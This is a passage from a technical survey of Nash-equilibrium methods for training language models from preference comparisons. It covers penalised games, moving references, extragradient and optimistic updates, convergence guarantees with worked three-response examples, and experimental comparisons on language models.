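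The researchers could directly measure the effect of averaging the weights using only saved checkpoints. They could draw each summary from a randomly chosen checkpoint, with each checkpoint's probability equal to its weight in the moving average, and have PaLM 2 compare these summaries with those of a fixed opponent. The effect would be the difference between this win rate and the averaged network's win rate against the same opponent.

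## Training methods that give the final policy its own guarantee

Distillation and weight averaging both try to recover the mixture after training in which the policies may have circled. A developer can instead change the update so that the policy itself converges, and then deploy the last network with a last-iterate guarantee. Under multiplicative weights, each update changes the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy by ln zₜ, which is never negative, minus a term that is zero when the equilibrium uses every response. Researchers have stopped the resulting drift away from the equilibrium either by adding a pull towards a reference model or by changing the opponent in the update so that ln zₜ becomes negative.

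### A pull towards a reference model

Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, adds a penalty to the game. Each player loses τ times the KL divergence from its policy to a reference model μ, usually the model that training starts from. The payoff of π against π′ becomes

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ).

This penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. In each round, Nash-MD forms the geometric mixture of the current policy and μ, with weight ητ on μ. It then takes a multiplicative-weights step from that mixture, using win rates against the mixture as scores. Munos and colleagues prove that

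KL after ≤ (1 − ητ) × KL before + 2η²,

where both divergences run from the penalised equilibrium to the policy. The factor 1 − ητ is the pull, and 2η² is the push that remains from the outward drift. With a fixed step size the two balance at a divergence of 2η/τ, so the policy ends up within about that distance. If the step in round t is 2/(τ(t + 2)), the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Unlike the regret bound, this one does not contain the number of possible responses.

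A rival policy π can still beat the penalised equilibrium in the original game, but its win rate exceeds one half by at most τ KL(π ‖ μ), because no rival gains by deviating in the penalised game. If π always gives the response y, this bound is τ ln(1/μ(y)). The same quantity ln(1/μ(y)) determines the length of a run in the regret bound.

In the three-response game with the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) as the reference and τ = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium is about (0.27, 0.28, 0.45), and its excess win rate is 0.029. With τ = 0.01, the excess falls to about 0.005. For a language model with τ = 0.01, a rival that writes a kind of answer with 1 percent probability under the reference wins at most 54.6 percent of the time. If the rival instead always gives one particular response with probability e^-200 under the reference, the bound on the excess is 2, which is useless because the excess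 cannot exceed 0.5. Lowering that bound to 0.05 requires τ = 0.00025, and by Nash-MD's formula it then takes 6.4 billion rounds to come within 0.02 nats of the penalised equilibrium.

Some developers want the penalised equilibrium itself rather than the original one. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty for cases where the judge is accurate only near the reference model's answers, or where the reference model is already known to be safe. In those cases the original equilibrium may be the wrong target, because it can depend on comparisons that the judge gets wrong.

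INPO, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, plays the same penalised game but scores responses against the current policy instead of the geometric mixture. Liu and colleagues show that each exact INPO update multiplies the divergence from the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2, provided that η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). At the largest permitted step, the divergence halves within about 70 updates when τ = 0.1 and within about 6,900 when τ = 0.01. A weaker penalty therefore moves the target closer to the original equilibrium, but the number of updates needed to approach it grows roughly with the square of the reduction in τ. Zhou and colleagues note that INPO's original proof also assumes that the policy never strays far from the reference model, and that nobody has verified this. RSPO, which adds regularisation to the self-play loss, also aims at a penalised equilibrium.

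### Moving the reference

COMAL removes the bias by solving a series of penalised games. It starts with the initial model as the reference, finds the penalised equilibrium, makes that policy the new reference, and repeats. A short calculation shows why this works. If πₜ is the reference, the penalised equilibrium π′ satisfies

π′(y) = πₜ(y) exp([P(y beats π′) − 1/2]/τ) / z.

This is a multiplicative-weights update with a step size of 1/τ, except that each response's score is its win rate against the new policy instead of the old one. Taking logarithms and averaging over the responses that π′ writes gives −ln z = KL(π′ ‖ πₜ), because π′ ties with itself. Averaging over the responses that an equilibrium π* of the original game writes then gives

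KL(π* ‖ π′) = KL(π* ‖ πₜ) − KL(π′ ‖ πₜ) − [P(π* beats π′) − 1/2]/τ.

Neither subtracted term is ever negative, so the divergence falls in every round by at least the distance the policy moved, whatever the value of τ. In the picture of someone walking round a circle in straight steps, each step now follows the direction of the tangent at its end point, so the walker lands inside the circle.

The table shows three exact COMAL rounds in the three-response game with τ = 0.1.

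| Rounds | a | b | c | KL from equilibrium | Excess win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.122 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Each row hides an inner run, since a solver such as INPO has to find the penalised equilibrium first.

Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but they give no convergence rate. They assume that the solver finds each penalised equilibrium exactly and that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can write. A softmax network gives every response some probability, so their theorem as stated leaves out prompts with a Condorcet winner, where the only equilibrium always plays the winner. The formula above covers those prompts too. If the winner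 w beats every other response by a margin of at least m, then −ln π′(w) falls by at least m(1 − π′(w))/τ per round, which drives the probability of w to one.

MPO, from Wang and colleagues, uses the same approach, with the reference called a magnet. The magnet stays fixed while the policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, and each update divides the remaining divergence by 1 + ηα, where α is the penalty strength and the step size η must be small relative to α. The magnet then moves to the policy just found. Wang and colleagues prove that the successive penalised equilibria get closer to the original equilibrium and converge to it, again without a rate. They also extend the analysis to approximate solutions of the penalised games.

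### Scoring against a preview

Solving a whole game at each step to choose the opponent to score against takes a lot of computation. The extragradient method instead makes one ordinary trial update, scores every response against the resulting policy, then discards that policy and uses the new scores to update the original one.

From (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 1, the preview is the policy from the earlier worked update, (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). The win rates of a, b and c against it are 0.412, 0.434 and 0.638, and updating the starting policy with these win rates gives (0.184, 0.470, 0.346). The KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.1220 to 0.1175, while the ordinary update raised it to 0.1267. Both updates change the divergence by ln z, and z is always above one in an ordinary update. Here the starting policy's win rate against the preview is about 0.009 below one half, which is enough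 to bring z below one.

Near the equilibrium, one lap around it takes about 30 updates with this step size. Over one lap, multiplicative weights nearly doubles the distance from the equilibrium, while extragradient nearly halves it.

EGPO, from Zhou and colleagues, combines this preview with a KL penalty of strength β. With exact updates, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update. If the estimated win rates have independent random errors with variance at most σ², the divergence shrinks at the same rate, but only down to a floor of 4σ² ln(3N)/β, where N is the number of possible responses. The theorem requires errors without heavy tails, a condition that averages of comparisons meet. For three responses and β = 0.1, reducing the floor to 0.02 nats takes about 1,100 comparisons per response in every scoring step. With β = 0.01, it takes ten times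 as many.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the last policy reaches a duality gap of ε in the original game after on the order of 1/(ηε) updates, up to logarithmic factors, where η is the step size. This result requires exact updates, a uniform reference policy and a β that shrinks with ε. Both theorems also limit the step size to at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. This limit is about one seventh for three responses, but it is practically zero for a language model because N is so large.

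Optimistic multiplicative weights saves the second round of scoring by reusing the scores of the previous round as the preview. With rₜ(y) for the win rate of y against πₜ, the update is

ln πₜ₊₁(y) = ln πₜ(y) + η [2rₜ(y) − rₜ₋₁(y)] + a constant.

Most results for this method concern the average policy, but Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for the final policy in the original game, with no penalty. It holds if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability and η times the largest margin over one half is below one half, which means η must be below 1.25 in the three-response game. After an initial phase of irregular movement, the policy's divergence from an equilibrium shrinks exponentially. Earlier proofs required the game to have only one equilibrium, and their bounds on the length of the initial phase grew exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability shrank, while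 the new bound grows polynomially.

The guarantee is still weak for large games because the exponential rate contains the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With only 1,000 responses, that cube is at most a billionth. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two actions per player. Their assumption excludes prompts with a Condorcet winner and the more plausible case where an equilibrium leaves out nearly every possible response.

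The exact form of ONPO, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same update. ONPO's own guarantee covers only the average policy, because ONPO omits the KL penalty that INPO's last-iterate guarantee depends on. But because the update is the same, Chen and colleagues' theorem also applies to exact ONPO in games where some equilibrium uses every response. The step size that Zhang and colleagues prescribe, at most one half, is small enough for the theorem.

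Constrained preference training has the same problem. The developer maximises one score, such as helpfulness, subject to a limit on another, such as harmfulness. A common method treats this as a game between the policy and a penalty weight, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays within it. The policy and the weight can cycle instead of settling, so the average policy can stay within the limit while the final policy exceeds it.

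### Two anchors and a result on a language model

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse policies with adjustable weights, which are closer to practice than tables of probabilities. They begin with plain self-play in the penalised game, where the policy writes two answers, a judge compares them, and one gradient step updates the policy. They show that this is the same as Online IPO, a common training method, apart from scaling and the clipping of large values. The last policy converges, but only if the penalty is strong enough.

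Their method, Nash Prox, removes this condition by adding a second penalty. The first, of strength β, keeps the policy close to the fixed reference model, as in INPO, and the second keeps it close to a recent version of itself. The theoretical version of the method holds that recent version fixed while self-play solves the game, then replaces it. This is COMAL's procedure applied to a game that keeps the β penalty, so the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. In the practical version, the recent version is a network whose weights are a moving average of the policy's weights, so it lags behind the policy throughout training.

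They tested it on Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. All methods started from the same fine-tuned model and trained small adapters, with a 2-billion-parameter model as the judge. A separate 27-billion-parameter model compared the final answers on prompts not used in training. The table gives the row model's win rate against the column model in percent, with a margin of error of at most 1.7 points at 99.9 percent confidence.

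| | Starting model | Online DPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3 | – | 52.8 |
| Online IPO | 93.6 | 47.2 | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3 | 53.4 | 56.3 |

Nash Prox differs from Online IPO mainly in its second anchor, so the 56.3 percent result suggests that the anchor helps. It does not show that the final policy is near an equilibrium, because that would require testing it against a rival trained specifically to beat it. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. They included both in a smaller artificial game with neural-network policies, where Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium and EGPO's single preview was not enough to stabilise training.

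### Playing the running average

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, keep an ordinary learning rule but change which policy each player plays. In round t, each player's rule proposes a policy πₜ, but the player plays π̄ₜ, the average of π₁ to πₜ. The last policy played is therefore the average of all the proposed policies, so it has the average's guarantee.

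The difficulty is that the rule needs to know how each response would have done against the opponent's private policy πₜ, while the player sees only payoffs against π̄ₜ. Linearity solves this. Since t times the average of t policies is their sum, the win rates satisfy

P(y beats πₜ) = t × P(y beats π̄ₜ) − (t − 1) × P(y beats π̄ₜ₋₁).

In the three-response game, response a wins 39 percent of the time against the starting policy, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). With multiplicative weights and η = 1 as the learning rule, the second private policy is (0.178, 0.478, 0.343), and the players' second move is the average of these two policies. Response a wins 40.09 percent of the time against that average. The formula gives 2 × 0.4009 − 0.39 = 0.412, which is a's win rate against the second private policy. The rule therefore receives the same numbers as in ordinary play and, by induction, produces the same policies.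 The reduction works for any learning rule and any game whose payoffs are linear in each player's policy and in the opponents' joint policy.

With optimistic multiplicative weights as the rule and a step size of one half, the excess win rate of the policy played in round T is at most 4 ln N/T. For three responses, 440 rounds are enough to reduce it to 0.01, compared with 5,500 rounds for the mixture under ordinary multiplicative weights. The bound holds in every round T. Cai and colleagues point out that a guarantee only for one round chosen in advance would be trivial, because players could use any ordinary method for T − 1 rounds and play its average in round T.

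A developer who deploys one model at the end of training needs only that trivial version, but both versions require an average policy that someone can play. For a language model, this is either the mixture of checkpoints, which the developer must store and score, or a single network that copies the mixture. A network with averaged weights would not work, because the formula would return wrong win rates. The recovery step is useful when independent players cannot see each other's private policies. A developer who trains one model against itself does not need it, because πₜ can write answers and the developer can score against them directly. Without that step, the method is ordinary self-play followed by deployment of the mixture.

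The recovery step also magnifies errors. If each measured win rate is off by up to δ, the recovered one can be off by up to (2t − 1)δ, so a distilled copy that shifts win rates by 0.01 could distort the scores in round 42 by up to 0.83. Random errors grow almost as fast, because the formula multiplies two independent estimates by t and t − 1 and subtracts one from the other. In round 42, a developer would need about 345,000 comparisons per response to estimate a recovered win rate with a standard error of 0.05, compared with 100 when scoring against πₜ directly.

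Cai and colleagues handle the case where players see only the outcomes of the responses they choose. In round t, they keep each policy fixed for a number of plays that grows roughly as t⁴, and players choose a random response with probability 1/t so that every response gets some data. The distance from equilibrium shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of plays, up to logarithms, so halving it takes about 32 times as many plays. This is faster than earlier guarantees for independent players with so little information. But 42 rounds take about 28 million plays, multiplied by the number of responses and a logarithmic factor.

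### What the theorems assume about each update

Most of these guarantees apply to a policy stored as a table and require each round's update to solve an optimisation problem exactly. Nash-MD, INPO, COMAL, MPO and ONPO all define the next policy as the one that minimises a loss, but in practice developers take a limited number of gradient steps on sampled answers before starting the next round.

Chen and colleagues compared training methods in small random games with 10 responses for table policies and 100 for neural networks. SPPO, MPO and ONPO each took ten gradient steps per round, and none converged, even after an extensive search over settings. Even with only ten steps, they took 3 to 10 times as long to run as methods that need one gradient step per update. The one-step form of optimistic multiplicative weights converged at the predicted exponential rate with table policies and did better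 than the other methods with neural networks. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the test on a language model.

Zhou and colleagues compared two implementations of Nash-MD on a 2-billion-parameter language model. One follows the exact update through single gradient steps, and the other is the approximate version that Munos and colleagues proposed for neural networks. The exact version beat the approximate one in 70 to 71 percent of comparisons, whereas EGPO beat the exact version in only 53 to 56 percent. In this experiment, the implementation of the update affected the results more than the choice of algorithm and the theorem behind it.

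The one-step form reproduces the exact update only if the answers in the training pairs are sampled uniformly from all possible responses, almost all of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximated uniform sampling by drawing from the current model's ten most probable tokens at a high temperature, so their language-model runs do not meet this condition either.

Step sizes differ from the theory even more. In the runs of up to 42 rounds, Liu and colleagues trained INPO and the first stage of COMAL with η = 500 and ητ = 1/3, which makes τ about 0.00067. For that τ, their theorem for the inner solver requires a step of at most 0.0013, about 375,000 times smaller than the one they used. They moved COMAL's reference after 12 rounds, when INPO had stopped improving. This is a sensible rule, but it does not show that the solver had reached the penalised equilibrium.

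Only Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for sampled gradient steps on a policy's weights. Their proof needs batches that grow during training, and it assumes that the gradient is small only where the policy is already close to a best reply to itself. They verify that assumption for tables of scores and for a restricted class of other policies, which does not include the networks used in language models. Errors in solving the inner games also leave a floor of 2e/β² on the divergence from the penalised equilibrium, where e is the error in each inner solution. With β = 0.01, a floor of 0.02 nats requires e to be at most one millionth.
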